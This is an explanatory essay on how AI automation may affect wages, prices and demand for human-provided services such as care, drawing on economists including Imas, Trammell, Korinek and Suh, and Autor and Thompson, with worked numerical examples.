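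People seem to want humans to keep doing a few jobs. Simon Friis and James Riley collected 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations from Americans, according to the abstract of *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). Respondents supported automating about 30 percent of the occupations with present AI, and 58 percent if future systems were more capable and cheaper, Allwork.Space (2026) reports. They strongly opposed automating about 12 percent on moral grounds. These included clergy, childcare workers and therapists, where opposition held even when the survey described AI as better, faster and cheaper, according to Harvard D3, a research institute. But respondents didn't have to pay for the human services they preferred. A parent who can't afford a childminder might think differently about a robot that costs a tenth as much.

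Finally, some buyers want a person even when a machine does the job as well. Chess programs beat every grandmaster, but people still pay to watch grandmasters play. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people would value 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks only if a human did them. This preference is likely to outlast the technical and legal obstacles, since better machines don't remove it.

But tastes can change, and some people have already formed emotional bonds with AI companions such as Replika. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues that these companions fill a gap for people who had no human alternative. A professional offers something else, because she is accountable for what she does and has chosen to be there. Patients who grew up with AI companions may nonetheless care less about this difference. Imas suggests that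 evolution will preserve the preference for dealing with people, because those who have it are more likely to find a partner and have children. That is speculative, and it would take many generations to matter.

When someone can't afford a human provider, it matters a great deal why people still provide the service. If no machine can lift a patient, or the law forbids it, a patient who can't pay a person goes without help, even if he would happily accept a machine. If people still do the work only because some customers prefer them, he can use the cheaper machine. The preference for human providers therefore threatens post-scarcity of needs the least, except where company is itself the need, as it may be for a small child or a lonely old man.

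### The Baumol effect

Suppose a chair and a care visit each take one hour of labour, and everyone earns £20 an hour. Ignoring materials and profit, each costs £20. Automation then cuts the labour in a chair to six minutes. The chair now costs £2 and the visit still costs £20, so a visit costs as much as ten chairs instead of one.

The visit still takes an hour, and the care company still has to pay £20 for that hour, because otherwise its carers would leave to make chairs. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. In its simplest form, the price of a visit, measured in chairs, is the hours of labour in a visit divided by the hours of labour in a chair, which here is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10.

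In practice, pay usually rises with productivity while average prices stay level or drift upwards, so people notice care getting more expensive rather than chairs getting cheaper. Suppose the combined price of one chair and one visit stays at £40. Hourly pay rises to £36.36, which is also the price of a visit, and a chair costs £3.64, so a visit still costs as much as ten chairs.

Anyone who earns the hourly wage can afford both chairs and care visits. Before automation, eight hours' wages bought four chairs and four visits. Now they buy 40 chairs and four visits. An hour of work still buys an hour of care, so expensive care doesn't mean that a country has become too poor to provide it.

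Someone without a wage has to pay for other people's time out of a state transfer, and how much time the transfer buys depends on how the state adjusts it. Suppose a disabled woman received £40 a day before automation and spent it on two visits from a carer. At the new prices, three reasonable-sounding rules for adjusting the transfer would give her very different amounts of care.

| What the daily payment keeps up with | Payment after automation | Visits it buys |
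|---|---|---|
| The price of two chairs | £7.27 | 0.2 |
| Average prices | £40 | 1.1 |
| Two hours' pay | £72.73 | 2 |

Suppose a chair gets cheaper and a care visit gets more expensive, but together they still cost £40. A payment that rises with average prices is enough for someone who buys one of each, but not for someone who needs mostly care. To keep paying for other people's time, that person must receive a payment that rises with wages. The budgets of tax-funded public services have to rise with wages for the same reason.

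Automation also moves workers into the services that people still provide. Suppose a town has 100 workers, and its people always want as many care visits as chairs. At first, 50 workers make chairs and 50 provide care, and the town gets 50 of each every hour. Once automation lets each chair worker make ten times as many chairs, nine workers make chairs and 91 provide care, and the town gets about 91 of each every hour. Chair-making has lost most of its workers, as farming did.

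The effect applies only to the part of a service that still takes someone's time. If half of the carer's hour goes on travel and writing notes, and machines take over both, the visit takes her 30 minutes and costs five chairs instead of ten. Imas makes a similar point about doctors, who spend much of their day on insurance forms and phone calls to drug companies. Services that people provide can therefore get much cheaper, but the time that machines cannot save, or that patients insist on having with a person, must still be paid for.

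### When displaced workers look for jobs in care

Carers' pay keeps up with pay in other jobs because carers could leave for those jobs. Suppose machines take over chair-making completely, so that a chair costs £2. The town's 50 chair-makers now want to be carers. A care company no longer has to match the chair factory's wages, and it can choose among twice as many applicants.

If all 100 people are to work as carers, households have to buy 100 visits an hour instead of 50. One way to get there is for the price to fall. How far it must fall depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If ε is this elasticity and stays constant, doubling the number of visits reduces hourly pay from £20 to

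£20 × (1/2)^(1/ε)

| Price elasticity | Hourly pay | Combined pay of 100 carers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £5 | £500 |
| 1 | £10 | £1,000 |
| 2 | £14.14 | £1,414 |

Before automation, the same 100 people earned £2,000 an hour between them. They earn less than that in every row, and both the original carers and the newcomers are paid less than before. At an elasticity of 0.5, the town gets twice as much care and pays half as much for it in total.

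Pay can stay at its old level only if households want more visits at the old price. They may well, because cheaper chairs leave them with money to spend. The town used to spend £1,000 an hour on 50 chairs, which now cost £100. If it spends the other £900 on care, it buys 45 more visits at £20, and nearly every chair-maker finds a job at the old wage. If it buys ten times as many chairs instead, it has nothing extra for care, and pay falls. Households also need incomes, because a chair that costs £18 less doesn't give a chair-maker who has lost his wage any money to spend.

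Whether the Baumol effect or the crowd of new applicants affects prices more therefore depends on demand. The town's extra spending on care keeps visits expensive and carers well paid. Without it, carers would earn less, which would make visits cheaper. The lower price would help households that have no wage and have to buy care, but it would hurt the carers.

Real workers can't change jobs as easily as the ones in the town. Someone who loses an office job can apply to clean houses next week but needs years of training to become a nurse. Newcomers would therefore push down pay first in services that anyone can enter, while licensed care stayed expensive. Imas told Patel that telephone operators who lost their jobs to automation between 1920 and 1940 found other work at lower pay.

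AI could also make some of the protected jobs easier to enter. Imas summarises work by David Autor and Neil Thompson finding that pay rose for bookkeeping clerks when software took over the simplest part of their job, because fewer people could do what remained. Inventory systems took over the hardest part of warehouse work, so more people could do the rest, and pay fell. If AI takes over diagnosis and leaves people to sit with the patient, medical pay might fall for the same reason. Even if demand for human care grows, present carers may not benefit. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* notes that women, migrants and people on lower incomes do a disproportionate share of this work, and that a higher price for care might not reach them.

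### Imas's case for a growing relational sector

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects households to use much of the money they save to pay for other people's time. They would spend it in what he calls the relational sector, which consists of goods and services whose value depends partly on a human having provided them. It includes live music and handmade furniture, as well as nursing, teaching, therapy, childcare and hospitality.

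His opening example is Starbucks, which sells a standardised product that machines can make easily. The company automated more of the work and cut café staff, then decided this had been a mistake and is now hiring more baristas per café. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and comfortable seats persuaded customers to stay. The example shows that a company can lose money by removing people too soon, but it is weak evidence of a lasting preference for human baristas. A machine could provide the ceramic cup and the seat, and customers may just have disliked the system Starbucks tried.

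The main argument is that people shift their spending towards services as they get richer. Economists measure this with the income elasticity of demand, the percentage by which spending on something rises when a household's total budget rises by 1 percent. Comin and two co-authors estimated it for American households at 0.37 for food eaten at home, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services. A household that spends 10 percent more in total therefore spends about 12 percent more on services, so services take up a larger share of its budget.

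Spending and jobs can move towards services for two reasons. Richer people want more services (the income effect), and when services get more expensive compared with goods, people keep buying most of them anyway (the price effect, which is the Baumol effect from the buyer's side). In the American data, if services became ten times as expensive relative to manufactured goods and households' overall standard of living stayed the same, households would buy about 55% as many services per manufactured good as before. Their spending on services relative to those goods would therefore rise to about 5.5 times its earlier level.

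Imas relies on an estimate that income effects account for over 75 percent of structural change, the long shift of jobs from farms to factories and then to services. The estimate comes from a 2019 revision of *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2015), which studied 39 countries since the Second World War. If income effects dominate, the relational sector could grow even if automation made all services and goods cheaper at the same rate, as long as richer people wanted more of what only humans can provide.

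The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Comin and colleagues attributed over 73 percent to income effects in the 2020 version of their paper, and "the bulk" in the final version, published in 2021. These percentages cover only the shifts within countries that their model predicts, not every change in the data. In the 2020 version, price effects alone account for 27 percent of the predicted shift between manufacturing and services, and for 36 percent in OECD countries. The economist Timo Boppart applied a different model of demand to American data and found that income and price effects were about equal.

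A bigger difficulty is that services are a much broader category than the relational sector. In the household data, they include rent, electricity and television subscriptions. Throughout the period, a richer family that wanted more medical care or better schooling had to hire people to get it. The estimate therefore shows that people want more services as they get richer, but not whether they want more people involved in providing them.

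In experiments, Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that a random group of others would be unable to get it. Participants were anonymous, so they weren't trying to impress anyone. Imas calls this mimetic desire, which means wanting something more because others want it and can't have it. Like Keynes's relative needs, this desire is hard to satisfy.

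In later work by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for physical art prints that differed in how much AI had contributed and how many copies existed. Being the only copy rather than one of many raised the value of human-made work by 44 percent and that of AI-made work by 21 percent. Imas thinks this is because people see anything made with AI as easy to reproduce, even when only one copy exists. But he told Patel that the price of an AI print was the same whether there was one copy or 500. In both accounts, exclusivity adds less value to AI-made work than to human-made work, but how much less is unclear.

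The label may also matter only when buyers have AI in mind. In separate research on art, according to Columbia Business School, people valued a work more highly when it was labeled as human-made and there was AI art to compare it with, but the label didn't raise their valuation when nothing mentioned AI. The label would still help human artists in a market full of AI art, where the comparison is hard to avoid.

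However, the art results are a poor guide to nursing. Patients want a kind and competent nurse, and few would value her more because other patients couldn't have one. Imas extends the argument to care and teaching, where he thinks people are partly paying for a person's attention and warmth. That is plausible, but it is a different motive from exclusivity, and the print experiment didn't test it.

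Spending patterns are more relevant. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and Imas reports that the gap is much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He counts nearly 50 million American jobs in broadly relational services. Most of them are in places like schools and care homes, which answers the common objection that not everyone can be an artist. But people may do many of these jobs only because machines can't yet, so the total is better evidence of where displaced workers could go now than of which jobs would survive full automation.

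Imas accepts that the labour share may fall and argues only that it won't shrink to nothing, which is a weaker claim than his critics sometimes suppose. He thinks the argument works best for rich countries, because poorer ones have built their economies on making commodities, and machines would take over that work. Within rich countries, he treats the Baumol effect as good news, because expensive human services mean well-paid jobs. That is true for people who can get those jobs, but someone who needs a carer and has no wage faces the same prices without the pay.

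### Trammell's reply

Trammell begins by showing how strong the case for human services could be. Suppose people's satisfaction u depends on machine-made goods K and human services L as follows:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1, so people in this example don't care much about being served by a human. But people can work only so many hours, which limits the quantity of human services, L, while machines can produce any quantity of goods, K. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the satisfaction from one more unit, which is 10e^(−K) for goods and e^(−L) for services. If L stays at 1, human services receive 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10, because people then have so many goods that another one is worth almost nothing.

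Trammell doubts that this will happen, because the prediction assumes that machines only make more of the same goods. Inventors also create new goods, which raise the maximum satisfaction that money can buy. He therefore replaces the first part of the formula with N(1 − e^(−K/N)), where N rises as new goods appear. If N grows in step with K, people never tire of machine-made goods, and the share of spending that goes to human services falls from 9 percent when K and N are both 10 to 1 percent when both are 100.

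He illustrates the point with Mongolia in the year 1000. A local economist might have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend nearly everything on singers. A thousand years later, the share of spending that goes to singers is still close to zero, because people buy new goods such as cars and smartphones. Soft drinks are a smaller example. The original Coca-Cola had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today, even though its maker could choose how much to sell. Americans drink far more soda than they did then, but companies kept inventing new kinds instead of just making more of the same one.

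New goods also compete with human services for people's limited time. If machines offer entertainment far better than any play, people might skip the play even if the tickets were free. Trammell thinks the same about driverless taxis, which many passengers already prefer to taxis with drivers. This objection is strong for entertainment and transport but weaker for care, because a patient who can't get out of bed alone has to spend time being helped, whether by a person or a machine.

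In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell objects to using how the rich spend today to predict how the average household will spend in the future. The rich have spent more on human services than the poor have since the Dark Ages, and people are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet the share of spending on human performers is still about zero. A medieval Englishman with 40 times the average income may have kept several servants, but his spending is a poor guide to that of an American on $40,000 a year, who can buy things that did not exist in the Middle Ages.

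Trammell and Imas both cite a study of American consumption by the economist Joachim Hubmer. He found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on goods and services that take a lot of labour, which supports Imas. He also found that labour's share of income fell as the country got richer, because technology kept making capital more useful, which supports Trammell. During the period he studied, people still had to build and run the machines, so full automation would probably favour capital even more.

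*Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences* (Struck and Velic, 2019) presents a model in which labour keeps a substantial share of income through centuries of automation because demand keeps moving to more sophisticated goods. Traditional services such as singing never took over the economy, but people found work making cars and writing software. If machines can invent and make new goods without people, though, spending on those goods won't pay any workers.

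Imas replies that the decline of craftsmen is only one stage in a longer history. Cheap factory shirts replaced handmade ones while most families were still short of clothes, and families that have enough may turn back to things made by people. He also says he is asking which sectors will provide jobs as goods get cheap, while Trammell is asking about the labour share in the very long run. Talking to Patel, he accepted that the labour share would go to zero if machines produced new varieties fast enough and the human sector did not.

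Given that concession, Trammell has the stronger case about the distant future, because machines that can do everything else could presumably also invent new products. Imas has the stronger case about the decades of partial automation, when nursing and teaching still need human workers, whether or not buyers prefer them. Neither case is enough to determine what a carer will earn. Trammell thinks wages may well rise even as the labour share falls, but he also thinks they could fall to zero.

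### What data would decide between them

Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to settle the question. He wants them to run conjoint tests, in which buyers choose between versions of a service that differ in price and in who does each task. One group might see a medical appointment run entirely by machines, and another the same appointment with a doctor who delivers the diagnosis. The difference in what the groups would pay is the premium for having a person do that task. The relational sector could be large if this premium is large across care and education and grows with income, but it will stay small if people pay the premium only for weddings and concerts.

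Researchers would also need to know how demand for each service responds to its price, and asking people may not be a reliable way to find out. *LifeVal* (2026) compared what people said they would pay for AI help in various activities with actual household spending, wages and how people felt during those activities. The match was only moderate, with an R² of about 0.4, meaning that one measure accounted for roughly 40 percent of the variation in the other. Wages reflect the supply of workers as well as the value of the work, so part of the gap is not due to errors in people's answers.

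*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey with about 2,400 usable answers on the subject, found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to pay something for it, but among those who would pay, trust didn't predict how much. Asking people only whether they like the idea of a human nurse could likewise fail to show how much they would pay for one.

Patel pointed out that no test of present products can measure demand for things that machines have yet to invent. To measure that, economists would have to follow household budgets over many years and record how much of each new product's price goes to workers, including those who make its parts. If Trammell is right, new products will take a growing share of spending, and less and less of that money will go to people. If Imas is right, richer households should keep moving money towards human providers even after a good, cheap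 machine is available. Driverless taxis offer an early test, because passengers in some cities can already choose between a driver and a machine for the same trip. Evidence from nursing will take longer but matters more, because people can do without a driver's conversation more easily than without care.

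## How workers lose income before automation is complete

Suppose a worker earns £4,000 a month and spends all of it, 40 percent on goods that machines can make and 60 percent on housing and human-provided services. Automation then makes the goods 80 percent cheaper, while rents and the prices of services stay the same. The goods now cost her £320 instead of £1,600, and everything else still costs £2,400, so the same purchases cost £2,720 in total. But a machine has also taken over her job, and the only work she can find pays £2,000, which leaves her £720 short every month.

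### The break-even rule

Let a be the share of her old spending that went on goods machines now make, and p the new price of those goods as a fraction of the old price. She can afford the same basket as before only if

new income ÷ old income ≥ (1 − a) + a × p

For this worker the right-hand side is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, so she breaks even at 68 percent of her old pay. The table gives the break-even percentage for other households.

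| Share of spending on automated goods | Prices halve | Prices fall by 80 percent | Goods become free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 90 | 84 | 80 |
| 40 percent | 80 | 68 | 60 |
| 60 percent | 70 | 52 | 40 |
| 80 percent | 60 | 36 | 20 |

Once goods are cheap, further price cuts help her little. Going from 80 percent off to free would lower her break-even point only from 68 to 60 percent of her old pay. If automation instead made another fifth of her spending 80 percent cheaper, her break-even point would fall to 52 percent. If rents and care became 10 percent more expensive, it would rise to 0.6 × 1.1 + 0.08, or 74 percent.

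The shortfall is largest at the start, because a wage can disappear in a month while prices take years to fall. Goods that get 15 percent cheaper every year take ten years to become 80 percent cheaper. For example, a worker whose pay halves in the first year could be £1,760 a month short at the end of that year and still about £715 a month short after ten.

The rule overstates her loss somewhat, because it assumes that she wants the same basket as before. When goods get cheap, people buy more of them and less of other things. Suppose she always spends 40 percent of her income on goods, whatever they cost. With £2,000 she can buy two and a half times as many goods as before, but only half as much housing and care. Her break-even point is then p^a, or 0.2^0.4, which is 53 percent of her old pay. That is about £2,100, so she is only 5 percent worse off. But few people can make up for losing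 half their housing or childcare by buying more clothes and gadgets. The harder it is for her to substitute goods for housing and care, the closer her break-even point is to 68 percent.

A colleague who keeps her job at £4,000 has £1,280 left after buying the old basket, so her real income has risen by 47 percent. If everyone in a town started on £4,000 and had the same spending habits, average real income would rise as long as fewer than 64 percent of them lost half their pay. A country's average real income can therefore rise for years while a large minority gets poorer.

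### Why wages can rise for a long time and then collapse

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) attributes high wages to the scarcity of labour. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was the scarce input, and populations grew until an extra worker produced just enough to survive on. Industry then made machines easy to multiply while the number of workers grew slowly, so labour became the scarce input. Average returns to labour in advanced countries have since grown about twentyfold. If machines can replace workers, firms can add to the supply of labour by building more machines, and labour loses the scarcity that made wages high.

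Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work out when that happens. They break work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, preferably measured as the computation a machine needs to do them. Walking over uneven ground feels easy to people but needs far more computation than adding up a spreadsheet. In their model, people can do every task, while machines can do only those up to a certain level of complexity, which rises over time. Where both can do a task, one machine does the work of one person. Every task is essential, so doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another.

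Take 100 tasks, 100 workers and 1,000 machines. When machines can do 50 of the tasks, firms put 20 machines on each of those and two workers on each of the rest. The tasks with two workers hold back production, so an extra worker is worth far more than an extra machine. As machines learn more tasks, firms have to spread them more thinly, while the workers crowd into the tasks that are left. The two numbers meet when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

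K / (K + L)

where K is the number of machines and L the number of workers. Here that is 1,000/1,100, or 91 percent. Below this threshold labour is scarce and a worker earns more than a machine. Above it, firms send some people back to tasks that machines can also do, and they pay a worker the same as they pay for a machine. People still have 9 percent of tasks to themselves at that point, but this no longer earns them anything extra.

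Korinek and Suh's example has ten times as much capital as labour and an elasticity of substitution of 0.2. The table applies their formulas to this example, with output and the wage both set to 1 before any automation.

| Tasks machines can do, out of 100 | Machines on each of them | Workers on each of the rest | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
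| 50 | 20 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 82 | 12.2 | 5.6 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 85 | 11.8 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 88 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 91 | 11 | 11 | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

The wage rises nearly sevenfold as machines take over the first 82 tasks, then falls by about 85 percent over the next nine. Output rises all the way to the threshold.

Automation affects wages in two opposing ways. It raises output because machines are more plentiful than the workers they replace, and this makes the remaining human work more valuable. It also pushes displaced workers into that remaining work, which lowers the value of each worker's labor. This crowding is mild at first but becomes severe as fewer tasks remain. In an economy with 100 tasks, automating the 51st puts about 2 percent more workers on each remaining task, while automating the 91st puts about 11 percent more on each. A long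 record of automation raising wages is therefore weak evidence that automating the next few tasks will raise them too.

The wage falls less when machines are less plentiful. With one machine per worker and an elasticity of 0.5, the formulas give a peak of about one and a half times the starting wage, reached when machines can do 30 percent of tasks. The wage then falls by just under a third. In both cases, people who lose one task move to another at once, so everyone still has work and the whole loss is in pay. Real workers may also spend months without a job.

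In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate whether automation in rich countries is still raising the average wage or has begun to lower it. The average wage is output per hour multiplied by the labour share, so automation raises it as long as output per hour grows proportionally more than the labour share shrinks. They estimate from American data for 1954 to 2019 that a 1 percent fall in the labour share raises the average wage by 2.4 percent. Their estimates for eleven other countries also show the average wage rising as the labour share falls. They attribute about 16 percent of the growth in American real wages over those years to the falling labour share.

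These estimates suggest that rich countries were still on the rising side, but they give little indication of how far away the peak is. The data end in 2021 at the latest, before AI could do much office work. The estimates also assume competitive markets, and Autor and Kausik accept that if market power caused the fall in labour's share, wages would go down instead. Another weakness is that their formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour of work, so measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would give a different answer.

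### The race with investment

Automation makes machinery more profitable, so people invest in more of it. More machines per worker raise the share of tasks that machines must be able to do before labour stops being scarce. With 20 machines per worker, that share is 95 percent. Wages therefore depend on how fast investment adds machines compared with how fast automation spreads to new tasks.

In the settings Korinek and Suh use for their simulations, capital can grow by 18 percent a year in the long run. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages eventually grow by 2 percent a year. Faster automation raises wage growth up to a rate of 9 percent, at which wages grow by 18 percent a year. Beyond that rate, wage growth slows as workers crowd into the remaining tasks. At 15 percent, wages grow by only 6 percent a year, and above 18 percent they fall to the level of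 a machine's earnings and stay there. The exact rates come from illustrative settings, but the pattern holds more generally as long as some tasks remain out of machines' reach at every date. Once machines can do every task, wages collapse however much people save.

Better tools can also help people with the tasks they still do. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that labour income near full automation depends on whether these improvements and changes in the wider economy together outpace the decline in human work.

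Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. They take the dates for the two AGI scenarios from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who guessed in 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
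| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, then a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

All four scenarios start with machines doing 61 percent of tasks and workers receiving 66 percent of income. With these settings, the wage after the collapse is about 64 percent below its starting level. Because the model has a single product, this figure measures the fall in what pay can buy. Someone who spends mostly on housing and care would lose more if their prices rose relative to everything else.

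The "bout of automation" scenario most closely matches late 2026, when AI does much more of the work on computers than of the work in kitchens and hospitals. The loss of income in this scenario is temporary, because investment catches up and labour becomes scarce again. But it lasts nine years, and households still have to pay rent during that time.

Korinek and Suh's results change considerably when they add other features to the model. If 10 percent of output goes to a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and after 25 years a worker earns no more than a machine. If machines also automate research, technical progress raises what both machines and workers can earn, and wages can recover even after a collapse.

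Another extension of the model lets workers differ in the most complex task they can do. Once machines pass a worker's limit, her pay falls to the cost of using a machine instead. Workers who can still do tasks that machines can't become scarcer and earn more. If automation approaches completion without ever reaching it, this group keeps shrinking and its pay keeps rising, while nearly everyone else is paid only what a machine would cost.

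### Gradual and abrupt transitions

In Restrepo's model, workers end up earning what it would cost to replace them with compute. How smoothly their pay reaches that level depends on whether the economy is short of compute or of AI systems that can do the work.

Suppose a paralegal can file documents, search past cases and interview witnesses, and a machine needs the least compute for filing and the most for interviewing. If systems for all three tasks exist but compute is expensive, firms automate filing first, once a machine costs no more than a paralegal. A paralegal's pay then falls in step with the price of compute, while paralegals gradually move to the other two tasks. After all paralegals have stopped filing, their pay can rise again, because growth elsewhere makes the remaining work more valuable. Firms automate interviewing last, and they start only when a paralegal's pay already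 equals the cost of the compute, so pay doesn't drop suddenly. Restrepo proves that total wages rise throughout this kind of transition, although each group's pay can fall for a time.

Suppose that compute is plentiful but nobody can build a system that interviews witnesses. Only paralegals can do this work, so their pay might climb to £60 an hour. Then someone builds a system that uses £8 of compute an hour. Paralegals' pay drops to £8 at once, because the other £52 was a premium they earned only while nothing could replace them. On this path total wages can jump down as well as up, and a worker always takes a pay cut when machines become able to do the last task she can do.

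The real transition could combine the gradual and abrupt paths. Patel pointed out in 2026 that an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though newer chips were better and the world had far more compute. In Restrepo's model, the value of compute falls steadily on the gradual path and can jump only on the abrupt one, when a new ability gives people new uses for compute. The rental price of one chip is weak evidence, but it suggests that the pace of the transition depends at least partly on new abilities.

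A shortage of compute doesn't always protect wages. Korinek and Suh consider a case where machines suddenly become able to do a batch of tasks, but only with special equipment, such as AI chips, that nobody has built yet. People keep doing the tasks at first, but each new data centre lowers wages until the last worker has left those tasks. After that, more equipment raises wages again. While the chips are scarce, their owners earn very high returns.

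Restrepo's guarantee that total wages never fall below their pre-AGI level is consistent with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse, because Restrepo compares the final wage with the wage in an economy that has no compute. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the wage after the collapse equals the wage before any automation, which is why the wage column in the example begins and ends at 1.0. A worker who lives through the change can still lose most of her pay, because wages rise to a peak before they collapse.

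The models also agree that wages fall when the range of tasks machines can do grows faster than the number of machines. Adding general-purpose machines raises total wages or leaves them unchanged, as does adding compute in Restrepo's model.

### Keeping the job and losing the pay

Pay can also fall in a growing occupation. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both did routine work that computers later took over. Over about 40 years, accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 percent while their employment fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 percent while their employment grew by 175 percent.

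Imas noted that computers took over the simplest tasks of accounting clerks and the hardest tasks of inventory clerks. Many more people could then do an inventory clerk's job. A worker's pay can fall this way even while demand for her occupation is growing, because the job no longer requires the skill that kept others out.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured the expertise each task requires by how specialised the words in its description are. When the expertise required by an occupation's remaining tasks rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 percent, and wages fell in proportion when the required expertise fell. Employment tended to move in the opposite direction. Separately, losing tasks of any kind lowered both wages and employment. These patterns across occupations predate present AI systems, and vocabulary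 is only a rough measure of expertise, but they fit the clerks' histories well.

The same AI software can help a senior programmer and harm a junior one. The senior programmer gains when it writes routine code, which she considers a chore, but writing that code is the expert part of the junior programmer's job. Autor and Thompson expect entry-level pay to fall, though the number of people doing entry-level work may grow because it takes less training. They also expect firms to need new ways of training people, since senior programmers start out as juniors.

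Economists disagree about whether new kinds of work can make up for these losses. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs only recombine small tasks that already exist, so machines that can do all those tasks can do the new jobs too. Writing prompts for an AI system, for instance, consists of drafting, reading and judging, which people did long before. Autor and Thompson put more weight on history. They point out that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 were in specialties that didn't exist in 1940, and that people are bad at imagining future jobs.

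Korinek and Suh have the better argument about machines that can do everything, but until such machines exist, history is a better guide. Even in that period, Autor and Thompson note, the people who benefit from new expertise are usually not those who lost the old kind. Few displaced factory workers became programmers. When factories destroyed many artisans' trades in the Industrial Revolution, working-class living standards took five decades to start rising.

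Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, show how some workers can lose income while the economy grows. They group workers by how their work relates to AI. Call-centre staff and routine coders do work that AI can replace, so their pay falls with the price of AI. Doctors and teachers use AI but don't compete with it, and their pay keeps pace with output. The pay of engineers who build AI rises faster than output.

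During this transition, the ratio between an engineer's pay and a replaceable worker's depends only on how productive AI is, so training more engineers doesn't lower it. If engineers account for half the cost of making AI, doubling AI's productivity quadruples the ratio. The model assumes that everyone finds work, so it leaves out unemployment, but it also assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for the replaceable workers, which probably makes their pay follow the price of AI too closely.

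### The messy middle

Molly Kinder, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calls this period *the messy middle* in an essay of that name, which she adapted from a memo to Patel. She calls the present Reality 1, in which AI is everywhere but employment is mostly intact. In Reality 3, machines can do essentially everything and the main problem is sharing the output. The messy middle is Reality 2, the years or decades in between, and she thinks people in Silicon Valley mostly skip over it.

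Kinder bases her case for a long middle on jobs like those in an airport, where someone has to calm passengers after a cancelled flight, push wheelchairs and unblock toilets. She doubts that most of these jobs will disappear within ten years. AI is best at replacing work done at a computer, which includes many of the best-paid jobs, so she expects losses to be concentrated among professionals while lower-paid in-person work continues. This would reverse the pattern of the Covid pandemic, when office workers were safe at home and nurses and grocery clerks bore the risk.

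She describes two people who lost income for reasons other than AI, but she thinks their losses preview what automation will do to workers. A senior official at USAID, the American foreign aid agency, earned about $200,000 until the government dismantled the agency, and is now considering a teaching job at about $80,000. A semiconductor engineer in his sixties also earned about $200,000 before he was laid off. He now makes $30,000 to $40,000 driving for Uber, and could lose that job to driverless taxis.

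Under the break-even rule, cheap goods could do little for them. The official would keep 40 percent of her pay, so she could keep her old standard of living only if goods that had made up at least 60 percent of her spending became free. For the engineer, the share would be at least 80 percent. Both figures would be somewhat lower in practice, because high earners pay more tax and don't spend all they earn.

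Kinder also describes a law firm that keeps its partners but hires far fewer junior lawyers because AI can do the research and drafting. Under Autor and Thompson's account, the firm could instead hire more juniors at lower pay. The outcome depends largely on how much more legal work clients buy when the price falls, and Kinder grants that demand could grow enough to preserve the jobs. She bases her forecast on reasoning about what AI can replace, and when she wrote the essay, she and her co-authors had not found widespread displacement in American data.

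Patel raised a stronger version of the idea with Trammell and Imas, in which AI displaces people faster than it creates the wealth to compensate them. Kinder mainly doubts that the winners would share, and she points to the campaign against a proposed tax on billionaires in California. She also argues that paying everyone the same amount would either be too little to replace a consultant's salary or so much that few people would clean hospital floors.

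Trammell replied that Patel's scenario is possible but requires "a pretty narrow window". If AI can replace enough workers to cause a new kind of political problem, he expects total output to be growing very fast too. He makes an exception for AI that is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces. Economists sometimes call this so-so automation, because it displaces workers without making production much more efficient.

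Suppose a programmer earns £100,000 a year and her next job would pay £40,000, so she would need another £60,000 a year to be as well off as before. If AI does her work for £98,000, her employer saves only £2,000 by replacing her. If AI does it for £10,000, the employer saves £90,000, more than enough to cover her loss. The saving covers her loss once AI costs less than her next job would pay. While the cost of AI falls from £100,000 to £40,000, replacing her saves her employer money, but not enough to cover her loss. If the cost halves every year, this period lasts about 16 months. She could keep her job during that time by accepting lower pay, if her employer agreed.

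This arithmetic supports Trammell's view for any one job. But jobs will enter the window at different times, so some workers could be in it for many consecutive years. Patel thinks that is unlikely to matter much, because an AI system that could replace every programmer could probably also do accounting and analysis, and the combined savings would be huge.

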